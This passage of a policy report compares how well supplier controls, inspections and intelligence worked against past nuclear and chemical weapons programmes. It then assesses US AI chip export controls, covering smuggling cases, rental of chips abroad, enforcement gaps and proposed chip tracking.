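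The surviving records also overrepresent failures. Governments keep refusals confidential, and a refusal that works leaves almost no evidence. If a licensing officer turns down an order for pumps and the buyer gives up, nobody finds out whether the pumps were for a weapon. Failures are easier to find because they tend to end in a court case, a seizure or a war. Starks, in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, built the first large sample of illicit technology transfers from export-violation cases that governments had published. Such cases can show how smugglers who were caught organised their trade, but not how many others got through or gave up.

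Any list of well-known weapons programmes has the same bias, because it omits the states that never started one. In 2014, when the NPT had about 190 members, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counted nine that had done secret nuclear work after joining or were suspected of it (*Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*). Most of the others probably never wanted a bomb. Some may have held back because inspectors would be watching or because they could not buy the equipment, but a count of known programmes cannot show how many.

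### Eight programmes against the four tests

The table compares eight programmes in six countries on denial, delay, timely detection and reversal. The approach or outside cause mainly responsible for each result is in brackets.

| Programme | Purchases denied? | Programme delayed? | Detected in time? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, chemical | Some, after 1984 (supplier controls) | Yes, in the late 1980s (supplier controls) | No, UN specialists confirmed it after the attacks | Yes, after 1991 (war, then UN inspectors) |
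| Iraq, nuclear | Few, as many goods were unlisted or licensed | Unclear | No, it came to light after the 1991 war (inspectors, intelligence, a defector) | Yes, after 1991 (war, then UN inspectors) |
| Libya, nuclear | Few | Yes (Libya's weak industry, and partly supplier controls) | Yes (intelligence, an informant) | Yes, 2003 (sanctions, talks, a seized cargo) |
| Iran, nuclear | A Russian centrifuge plant, 1995 (American pressure) | Yes, but the causes are in dispute | Yes, 2002 (an exile group, intelligence) | In part, from 2015 (sanctions, diplomacy), but it did not last |
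| North Korea, nuclear | Aluminium tubing, 2003 (German catch-all control) | Plutonium work, 1994 to 2002 (a negotiated freeze) | Yes, 1992 (inspectors, with American satellite images) | No |
| Pakistan, nuclear | Few, as many goods were unlisted | Probably (weak industry, a difficult design) | Yes, by 1979 (American intelligence) | No |
| Syria, chemical | Unknown, but Belgian solvents got through | Unknown | No, the sarin attacks came first | In part, from 2013 (threat of air strikes, later a new government) |
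| Syria, reactor | None known, as North Korea allegedly helped to build it | No sign of it | Yes, by 2007 (intelligence) | Yes, 2007 (Israeli bombing) |

No programme in the table ended because suppliers refused to sell. Refusals delayed the buyers and raised their costs, most clearly in Iraq's chemical programme, where the buyer later admitted it. War, the threat of force or a bargain over sanctions led to every full or partial reversal, and in most cases inspectors then checked that the weapons or equipment were gone.

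Outsiders found five of the eight programmes in time to act. Intelligence services or exiles found four of these, and inspectors found North Korea's with help from satellite photographs. Detection did not guarantee action, and both Pakistan and North Korea tested weapons after their programmes were found.

The comparison suggests that supplier groups mainly delay programmes and raise their cost, while declarations mainly protect declared sites. Hidden programmes came to light largely through intelligence, defectors and seizures. Eight cases are too few to put numbers on any of this, and another judge might fill in several cells differently, especially those about delay.

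### Kemp's challenge to supplier controls

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the US State Department, doubts that refusing to sell can still delay a determined state for long. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret studies by the American and British governments. In *3Questions*, an MIT News interview, Kemp put the number of programmes at 21 and said the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

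Engineers developed the basic centrifuge in the 1960s, and since then ordinary factories have improved while the requirements for building it have stayed the same. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could now build one without foreign help and without materials that export controls can cover. A small secret plant is also very hard to detect, so governments could not rely on inspectors to make up for weaker controls. If both claims are right, governments have to work on the reasons states want weapons, such as fear of a neighbour or a wish for status.

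Accounts of the study differ slightly on how many programmes were independent. Jenkins reports that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report, says that 14 countries managed with only minimal technical and human resources. Both counts are about two thirds of the 20 states.

Some of these efforts were tiny. Australia's programme began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. But Australia, Italy and Sweden, all part of this history, were industrial countries with strong universities, and a working centrifuge is far from a plant with thousands of them. Kemp argues, however, that many or most of today's developing countries could find the same modest resources.

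Kemp allows for exceptions. A state still has to know how to run a research programme, and Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because they did not. Export controls can make this weakness worse. They also help keep high-performance centrifuges from spreading and still work against routes to a bomb that do not use centrifuges, so Kemp does not propose abolishing them.

The Carnegie Endowment (2010) took the opposing view, stating that countries seeking nuclear weapons usually get help from other states, firms and illicit networks. It was introducing a discussion with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had each written a book on nuclear suppliers. This need not contradict Kemp, who counted centrifuge programmes, including many in states that never tried to build a weapon, whereas Kroenig and Albright were discussing states that wanted one. Most of the countries that could build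 centrifuges by themselves went no further than centrifuges. Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea wanted weapons or were suspected of wanting them, and all four obtained foreign designs or parts.

There is therefore little historical evidence about the case that worries Kemp most, a capable state that sets out to build a bomb in secret and needs nothing from abroad. Supplier controls may have delayed the buyers they faced and still be useless against such a state. As industry spreads, more states will be able to attempt this.

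Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, objects that access to a technology is only the start. Drawings and sample machines do not pass on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Khan's stolen plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they omitted the reasons the designers chose particular materials and dimensions. An organisation must then turn the design into reliable production, which badly governed programmes have struggled to do. Montgomery agrees with Kemp that management matters a great deal, but expects management problems to hold back many more states than Kemp does.

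Jenkins is sympathetic to Kemp but doubts that the political work still lies ahead. Jenkins thinks the NPT already does much of it, because its members benefit from their neighbours' restraint and do not want an arms race. The treaty's record fits that explanation, but it also fits the possibility that most states never wanted nuclear weapons.

### How long the delays lasted

Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simpler home-grown designs. This four-year difference is the closest thing to a measured delay in this literature. Montgomery attributes it to Pakistan's weak industry and an unnecessarily complicated design rather than to export controls. Khan had stolen plans for a machine that its European developers had already abandoned, and adopting it meant changing all of Pakistan's enrichment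 plans.

Few controls covered the parts that Pakistan bought abroad in the late 1970s, so a lack of skill probably held it back more than a lack of willing sellers. The four-year figure also comes from comparing Pakistan with an average of other countries, which had different budgets and priorities. Nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken with a simpler machine.

Iran took much longer. It bought its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 and announced in April 2006, 19 years later, that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. Its engineers recognised that the design was poor, but according to Montgomery they could not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009. Export controls, bad parts from the Khan network, the war with Iraq until 1988, and the suspension of enrichment that Iran agreed with European governments in 2003 all contributed to the delay, but no one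 has published a convincing estimate of how much each contributed.

Analysts disagree even about whether buying from Khan slowed Iran down. Montgomery argues that the network led its customers onto a difficult path and that the spread of its centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. The shared design gave intelligence services telltale parts to look for, and knowledge of it later helped saboteurs attack Iran's plant, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. Albright and Hinderstein thought that the network's drawings and samples had let Iran's engineers skip years of research.

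Buying from Khan slowed Iran down if it would otherwise have built a simple centrifuge in two or three years, but made its programme possible if it would have struggled to build any centrifuge. Montgomery's argument is convincing for Libya, which never assembled its plant, but less convincing for Iran, which went on to enrich uranium about two years after governments had closed the network.

North Korea got more from Khan's network than Iran did. It chose a better Pakistani centrifuge design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium and did not depend on Khan's centrifuges. Its missiles are further evidence that a wide embargo can fail against a state that keeps spending. The analyst Daniel Salisbury writes that North Korea has made huge advances in ballistic missiles despite one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history.

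Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, found that traditional nonproliferation tools had largely not affected trade by the main secondary suppliers, Russia, China and North Korea, although they sometimes slowed a buyer's programme or made it more expensive. Russia was by then a member of three supplier groups, so joining them had not been enough to stop its sales.

### What the trade statistics show

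A statistical study can include the ordinary transactions that case histories leave out. In *Exporting Mass Destruction?* (2008), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested eight hypotheses using data on licensed American exports of dual-use items to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. He expected governments to sell freely to countries with which they had security ties and to hold back from countries that threatened them.

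Democracies received more of these goods, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain, though it was not necessarily large. States that had weapons of mass destruction, or were pursuing them, did not necessarily receive less. The results varied slightly with the measure of exports used.

This result is troubling for supplier controls because the United States has usually been their strongest advocate, but it does not prove that the controls failed. Some states with weapons were American friends, and licensing officers may have approved harmless items for suspect countries while refusing the dangerous ones. Figures on approved exports leave out both the exports that officials refused and the goods that needed no licence, such as many of those that Pakistan and Iraq had bought.

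*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. The data strongly supported Fuhrmann's argument that suppliers used these agreements mainly to strengthen allies and other useful partners, and gave very little support to the idea that norms and nonproliferation decided who received help. India's exemption from the nuclear group's safeguards condition, granted in 2008, after the data end, fits this pattern well.

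Neither study isolates the effect of belonging to a supplier group, which would be hard to do because governments often tighten their export laws to be admitted. If risky sales fall after a country joins, the cause might be the new law, the membership or the change of policy behind both. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare members with similar countries that did not join, and there are few of those among the major exporters.

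In *Beyond Economics and Security*, Pryor (2016) compared how the United States, Britain and Japan, all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, handled sensitive exports to China from the late 1990s, and found that they applied the same controls differently. Pryor quotes an earlier account, from 2004, of European and Japanese governments approving chipmaking equipment at least two generations ahead of Wassenaar's threshold. When Washington blocked or slowed a sale, European and Japanese suppliers quickly made the sale instead.

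Members can also differ in how they apply a list they have agreed. In December 2013 all 41 of Wassenaar's members at the time agreed to control certain surveillance systems. The European Union put the rule into effect in 2014. In the United States, software companies, members of Congress and campaigners objected, and in March 2016 the government said it would ask Wassenaar to drop the controls. A study that only counted members would have treated the EU and the United States as equally strict. Pryor's comparison covers only three exporters and one buyer, China, but differences between members should matter most there, because China is both a huge customer and the destination they disagree about most.

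### Bombs from inspected material

Defenders of safeguards often say that no state has built a nuclear bomb by diverting inspected material. The claim is literally true. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a reactor that nobody inspected, and Pakistan enriched its uranium in a plant outside safeguards. Iraq planned to use inspected reactor fuel, but the 1991 war stopped the work.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, "clearly involved the diversion of nuclear material" (Findlay 2015, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*). Much of the plutonium came from spent fuel that inspectors had kept under seal during the freeze. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the NPT and then extracted the plutonium. The seals served their purpose, since everyone knew at once that the fuel was no longer being monitored. But the claim that inspections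 prevent diversion holds only for states that let the inspectors stay, and a state that wants a bomb can expel them.

Smaller diversions have happened. In 1985 Romania secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, tens of thousands of times less than a bomb requires. Findlay reports that the IAEA had agreed to exempt a small quantity of spent fuel from safeguards and that the Romanians then experimented on it. Inspectors did not notice, but in 1992 the government that replaced the Ceaușescu regime reported it and asked for an inspection. Libya's secret experiments at Tajura were similarly small.

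In September 1981 the head of the IAEA told its board that inspectors could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. Both reactors were under safeguards, but Pakistan had begun to make its own fuel outside inspection, and a similar problem had arisen in India, so an operator could have put unrecorded fuel through a reactor. Both governments accepted extra measures, and the agency later reported that it could verify the plants again. No evidence of a diversion emerged, but that does not prove that none took place.

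The record of zero bombs is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if all nine states in Jenkins's count had tried to make a bomb from inspected material and failed, that would not rule out a fairly high chance of success. With a 28 per cent chance per attempt, nine failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, since 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. In fact nearly all of the nine chose undeclared material or sites, which suggests that they expected inspectors to notice anything missing from the declared ones. The record is therefore better evidence that safeguards deter than that they would catch a serious attempt.

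That protection costs money. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, notes that the amount of material under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010 while inspection days stayed about the same. The protection now faces a new test in Iran, where the IAEA could not account for declared stocks of highly enriched uranium after the bombing of June 2025.

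### Who found the hidden programmes

Roberts found that among Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, the IAEA itself had detected violations only in North Korea. The agency still appeared to have met its formal goals for timely detection in all four countries, because those goals applied to declared material. Herman Nackaerts, then head of the safeguards department, said in July 2011 that the system had been "manifestly failing in its primary objective" in cases such as Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran. Roberts wanted the agency to adopt clearer measures of its own performance, because it could meet the existing ones while missing violations.

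The Additional Protocol has had at least one success that did not depend on inspectors or spies finding anything. In 2004, while making its first declarations under the Protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium as recently as 2000 and had done other unreported work as far back as 1979. The wider duty to declare had either made the government look into its own laboratories or made staying silent riskier. South Korea is a democracy with close ties to Washington, so the same duty might produce much less disclosure from a government determined to hide a weapons programme.

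Inspectors can also look for warning signs in how a state behaves. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), failures to meet safeguards obligations had turned up in every recent case in which the IAEA's board found a state in breach (North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria). But lesser lapses are common. The IAEA reported for 2012 that 71 of the about 180 states with safeguards agreements had not answered its requests for information in time. A slow reply is a poor warning sign by itself, much like a transfer discrepancy in the chemical trade.

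Intelligence services did better at finding hidden plants, but other governments often doubted what they said. Findlay writes that several states had been briefing the IAEA on possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s, but the agency could act only in 2002, when an exile group made specific public allegations. When the United States showed the board satellite images of North Korea in 1993, the first time any government had shared intelligence there, North Korea's ambassador called them fake. Iran later dismissed foreign documents about its weapons research as "100 percent political". An accused government finds it harder to dismiss samples inspectors have taken from its own buildings, so intelligence and inspection have worked best together.

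Agreement on the facts has still not produced agreement on what to do. Findlay compared the IAEA board's votes on Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011, and found steadily declining support for declaring a state in breach. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025) examines the 22-page report that the IAEA sent the board on 31 May 2025 about undeclared nuclear material and equipment at four Iranian sites. The board found Iran in breach on 12 June, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

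## AI chip export controls and how well they have held

No treaty requires states to declare their AI chips or open their data centres to inspectors. Governments that want to keep the chips from a rival therefore have only supplier controls, such as lists of restricted goods, export licences and licence refusals. The United States has led the use of these controls so far and decides which AI chips China may buy, while the Netherlands and Japan restrict some of the machines China needs to make its own.

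### The American rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that issues and enforces export licences, began to require a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment, and chips made outside the United States with American technology. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has them made in Taiwan. The rule therefore covers chips that never pass through the United States, whereas a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls what leaves its own territory.

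The rule defined the chips by their performance, and Nvidia lawfully designed new ones for China that fell just below the limit. The first versions calculated almost as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the bureau changed the performance measure, which stopped those sales, and Nvidia released a much weaker chip, the H20. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

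In January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration, the bureau tried to extend the controls to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that the bureau formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026. For those 18 months, exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

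### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools

American chip controls would be much less effective if China could buy the machines to make equivalent chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. Japanese firms are major suppliers of other chipmaking equipment. After American lobbying, Japan began to require export licences for 23 more kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require them for the more advanced of ASML's older machines that September. Neither government named China in its rules, and the three governments never published the terms of their understanding.

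Chinese companies stocked up in the months before the new rules took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from under a tenth at the start of 2023 to nearly half in the third quarter. All of those sales were lawful. Pryor found that when Washington was first to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in the 1990s, European and Japanese firms took the orders. The allies followed Washington's controls in 2023, but nearly a year later.

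### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a far more capable chip than the H20. The bureau changed its policy in January 2026 to review each application individually, subject to security conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

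Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). A month later, the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

By then American licensing was no longer the only obstacle. Beijing was approving imports case by case, and most of each company's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's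 exit*, 2026).

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

That figure is hard to reconcile with outside estimates. A week earlier, Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since December 2025. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. Part of the gap may be chips that Chinese firms bought but had to keep abroad, and part may be other equipment in the total. Outsiders cannot say within a factor of two how many chips went where, even for sales that Washington licensed one by one.

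### Compared with the older groups

| | Older supplier groups | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | All members, by consensus | The United States for chips; the Netherlands and Japan, under their own laws, for many of the tools |
| Number of suppliers | 35 to 48 member countries | A handful of companies in a few countries |
| Treaty behind them | The NPT for the nuclear group, and the chemical and biological weapons treaties for the Australia Group; none for the missile regime or Wassenaar | None |
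| What the buyer's government has promised | For nuclear trigger-list goods, inspection of all its nuclear material | Nothing general |
| Main target | Any state seeking the weapon | China, which makes AI chips itself |
| How rules change | Usually once a year, and one member can block a change | Whenever one government decides |

Having few suppliers helps. In the hypothetical example of a machine tool made by several countries, the agreement held with three sellers and failed with five. The most advanced AI chips are closer to the three-seller case. The United States can also threaten to cut a foreign seller off from American technology, a much heavier penalty than being exposed to the group's other members.

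The country tempted to sell has instead been the leader, the United States. Nvidia is American, and when Washington relaxed the rules in 2025, it took a share of the proceeds. No other government had to agree to the exemption for Nvidia's H200 chips, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed every member's consent to exempt India in 2008, which took three years of argument. The consensus rule that lets Russia block additions to a control list would also have let an ally block the H200 exemption.

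AI chip export controls have a weaker claim on other countries than nuclear controls because no treaty backs them. Nearly every state has accepted the duty that Article III.2 of the NPT places on nuclear suppliers, and the buyer has usually renounced nuclear weapons. China has made no promise about AI chips that buying them would break. Malaysia and Thailand have made none either, so when the United States asks their officials to stop a shipment, it is asking them to help enforce American law.

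### Smuggling: charges, pleas and denials

The largest criminal case concerns servers, the computers that hold AI chips in a data centre. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people linked to the company with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China illegally. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that, according to the indictment, the three used a company in Southeast Asia to hide the customers in China. The indictment also alleges that the conspirators showed inspectors stand-in equipment in place of servers that had already gone to China.

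One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea is good evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew.

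Other cases are at earlier stages, and much of what the press has reported about them comes from unnamed officials or from company papers.

| Who | Stage by November 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun, Super Micro contractor | Pleaded guilty | Admitted four counts |
| Wally Liaw, Super Micro co-founder | Charged | Denies the charges |
| Chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore | Charged | Pleaded not guilty |
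| Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips | Under investigation | Categorically denies smuggling |
| Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer reported to rent banned servers inside China | Press reports based on financing documents | Disputes the documents |

Grunewald finds that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need and gets them anyway. Licensing officers ask about such mismatches when they judge an order for machine tools. But for most of this period, chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand did not need the kind of licence that would have prompted the question.

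### How many chips

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips rest on incomplete evidence. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute", meaning the computing power available to Chinese companies for AI.

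The number of smuggled chips can be estimated from what suspect buyers spent. Two people who know an alleged broker told *The Information* that the broker had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. At that price, about $31,000 per chip, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would pay for about 80,000 chips.

Electricity offers a separate check. A company in Bangkok reportedly received the servers in the Super Micro case. Grunewald estimates that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in all. Spread over 80,000 chips, 100 megawatts is 1.25 kilowatts each, a realistic figure for a chip with its share of the server and the cooling. The estimates from money and power are therefore consistent. It is hard to believe that so much equipment was running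 unnoticed in Thailand, though the electricity estimate cannot show where the servers went.

Adding the reported totals together could count the same shipment more than once. The totals also rely on a few anonymous accounts, which may be exaggerated, and they leave out undetected smugglers. The numbers are also unsettled. For example, Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them.

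If Grunewald's estimate is right, the leak is large. If smuggled and rented chips make up 45 per cent of the computing power available to Chinese companies, they have multiplied that power by 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. The estimate does not measure how much computing power the companies would have had if Washington had never restricted sales. China's largest technology companies are rich enough to have bought far more chips than they did, so the controls could be leaking badly and still be keeping China's computing power well below what it would otherwise have been.

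### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning or importing it. For example, an operator in Malaysia could buy servers and install them in a local data centre. Engineers in Shanghai could then log in over the internet, run a training job for two months and download the finished model. Because the servers stay in Malaysia, customs officers have no smuggled cargo or false documents to find.

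Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

The older control systems faced nothing quite like chip rental. The nearest parallel is a country paying a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, but the enriched uranium has to travel back across a border and be recorded in the importer's nuclear material accounts. An AI model trained on rented chips can return as a file. Rental does give a government one advantage over smuggling, because the chips stay where the operator can cut off the customer, while chips smuggled into China are out of reach.

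In November 2026 the United States introduced a rule to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments, according to BIS (2026). Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, a seller needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based there.

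The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The rule counts data centres that share workloads as one system, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting work between sites. It also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

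The same rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

It is too early to know how well the rule will work. The test depends on what the seller knows, and a customer can conceal its parent company as easily as a buyer of precursors could conceal a factory's purpose. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, although Kress expected orders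 for newer chips to make up for the loss.

### Who enforces the rules

The bureau has few staff for a job of this size, and its computer systems are old. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the Trump administration asked Congress to give it $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would leave it short of resources. The request is less than a fifth of the value of the goods in the Super Micro case, and the money would also have to pay for controls on every other American dual-use item.

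The way companies sell the chips makes the controls harder to enforce. Nvidia sells some directly and many through server makers, which may sell to distributors that supply a large number of small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert the chips. American guidance tells exporters to investigate warning signs and forbids deliberate ignorance. In practice the standard resembles a catch-all control and has the same weakness, because a seller with no suspicion commits no offence.

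Another gap is that the bureau's own records add up what exporters shipped to each customer over the years (receipts, in nuclear accounting terms) but do not give the number of chips the customer has now (closing stock).

Congress is considering a partial remedy, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. It would require sellers to equip exported AI chips with a way to check whether anyone has diverted them, but it would not create a register of every chip, as some have proposed. A House committee approved a version in March 2026. By mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might attach to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress usually passes the defence bill, and negotiators expected to finish its text in December.

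The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The options include inspections of the buyer's site, written assurances from companies, and signals from a chip that show roughly where it is. A written assurance is little better than the end-use statements that Iraq's suppliers collected in the 1980s, whereas a signal would give the bureau information that does not depend on the buyer's word. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare, and that the department would have up to a year to impose any requirement. The first objection has force, since nuclear inspectors can give as little as two hours' notice for some buildings.

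The American chip industry's trade association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

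### China as a producer

Khan's customers wanted goods they could not make, but China already makes AI chips, and the controls have given its companies a strong reason to buy domestic ones. James reported in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips dominated the country's market by the time the first H200s arrived.

That describes what Chinese companies buy openly at home, which is only part of the computing power they use. If smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of that power, Chinese-made chips can provide only part of the rest, which also includes the Nvidia chips that China bought lawfully before and between the bans. Chinese companies still go to great trouble and expense to get Nvidia's products, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet a full substitute.

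The controls on tools are meant to keep it that way, and they have slowed Chinese producers without stopping them. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced chips for the telecoms company Huawei with ASML's older machines. Chinese designers have also used foreign factories. In October 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by TSMC of Taiwan, although American rules barred Huawei from ordering there. TSMC cut off the customer that had placed the order. The customer denied any dealings with Huawei. The bureau now presumes that an advanced chip ordered by an unapproved designer is an AI chip for data centres unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways of doing so.

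China has also moved to restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some kinds of models, software agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps, leaving open the kind of remote access that Washington restricted a month later. It also exempts technology that is already public. The two largest AI powers would then each license exports to the other under national law, with no common list and no duty to consult. If Chinese chips improve enough to sell widely abroad, the United States will face a capable supplier that never agreed to refuse anyone, as the older supplier groups long have with Russia and China.

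## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

Refusing to sell a product works best when few firms make it and buyers cannot do without it. Declaration requirements are most effective if inspectors can count the product and check the count. AI chips meet each set of conditions only in part.

### Six properties compared

| Property | Nuclear material | Centrifuges | Chemical precursors | AI chips | Favours |
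|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable units | Fuel assemblies only; inspectors must measure the rest | Yes, but they travel as parts | No, sold by weight | Yes | Declarations |
| Number of makers | Few | Within reach of many states | Many | One to three firms at many steps | Refusing sales |
| Civil demand | Mainly power stations | Very small | Large | Very large | Declarations |
| Detectability | Leaves traces | Small plants are hard to find | Leaves traces | No traces; only the largest sites stand out | Refusing sales |
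| Obsolescence | Almost none | Slow | Slow | A few years | Refusing sales |
| Use at a distance | No | No | No | Yes | Declarations |

Chips are easier to account for than most nuclear material. At a large plant that handles plutonium powder, measurement error can hide the loss of more than a bomb's worth. Chips can be counted one by one, and each advanced chip contains a unique cryptographic key that can prove its identity. Chip records should therefore match the physical count exactly, as with fuel assemblies at a power reactor.

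The best argument for refusing sales of AI chips is that few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are each controlled by one to three companies. That concentration would also make it easier to keep a register of each chip's owner and location. Belfield thought in 2024 that reports from six companies, none of them Chinese, would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

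Civil demand for AI chips makes refusing export licences costly and hard to target. A licensing officer can ask why an engine-parts factory needs such a precise machine tool, but a cloud company that orders 10,000 AI chips is making an ordinary purchase. The officer learns more from where the chips go and who uses them afterwards. Belfield and colleagues estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a register could exempt nearly all chips.

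Hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material. Inspectors at Yongbyon learned from dust what the plant had done, but chips leave no such residue. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They expect covert sites to be hard to detect, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. A declaration regime is weak against goods that inspectors cannot find, which favours refusing sales, or at least recording chips from the factory onwards.

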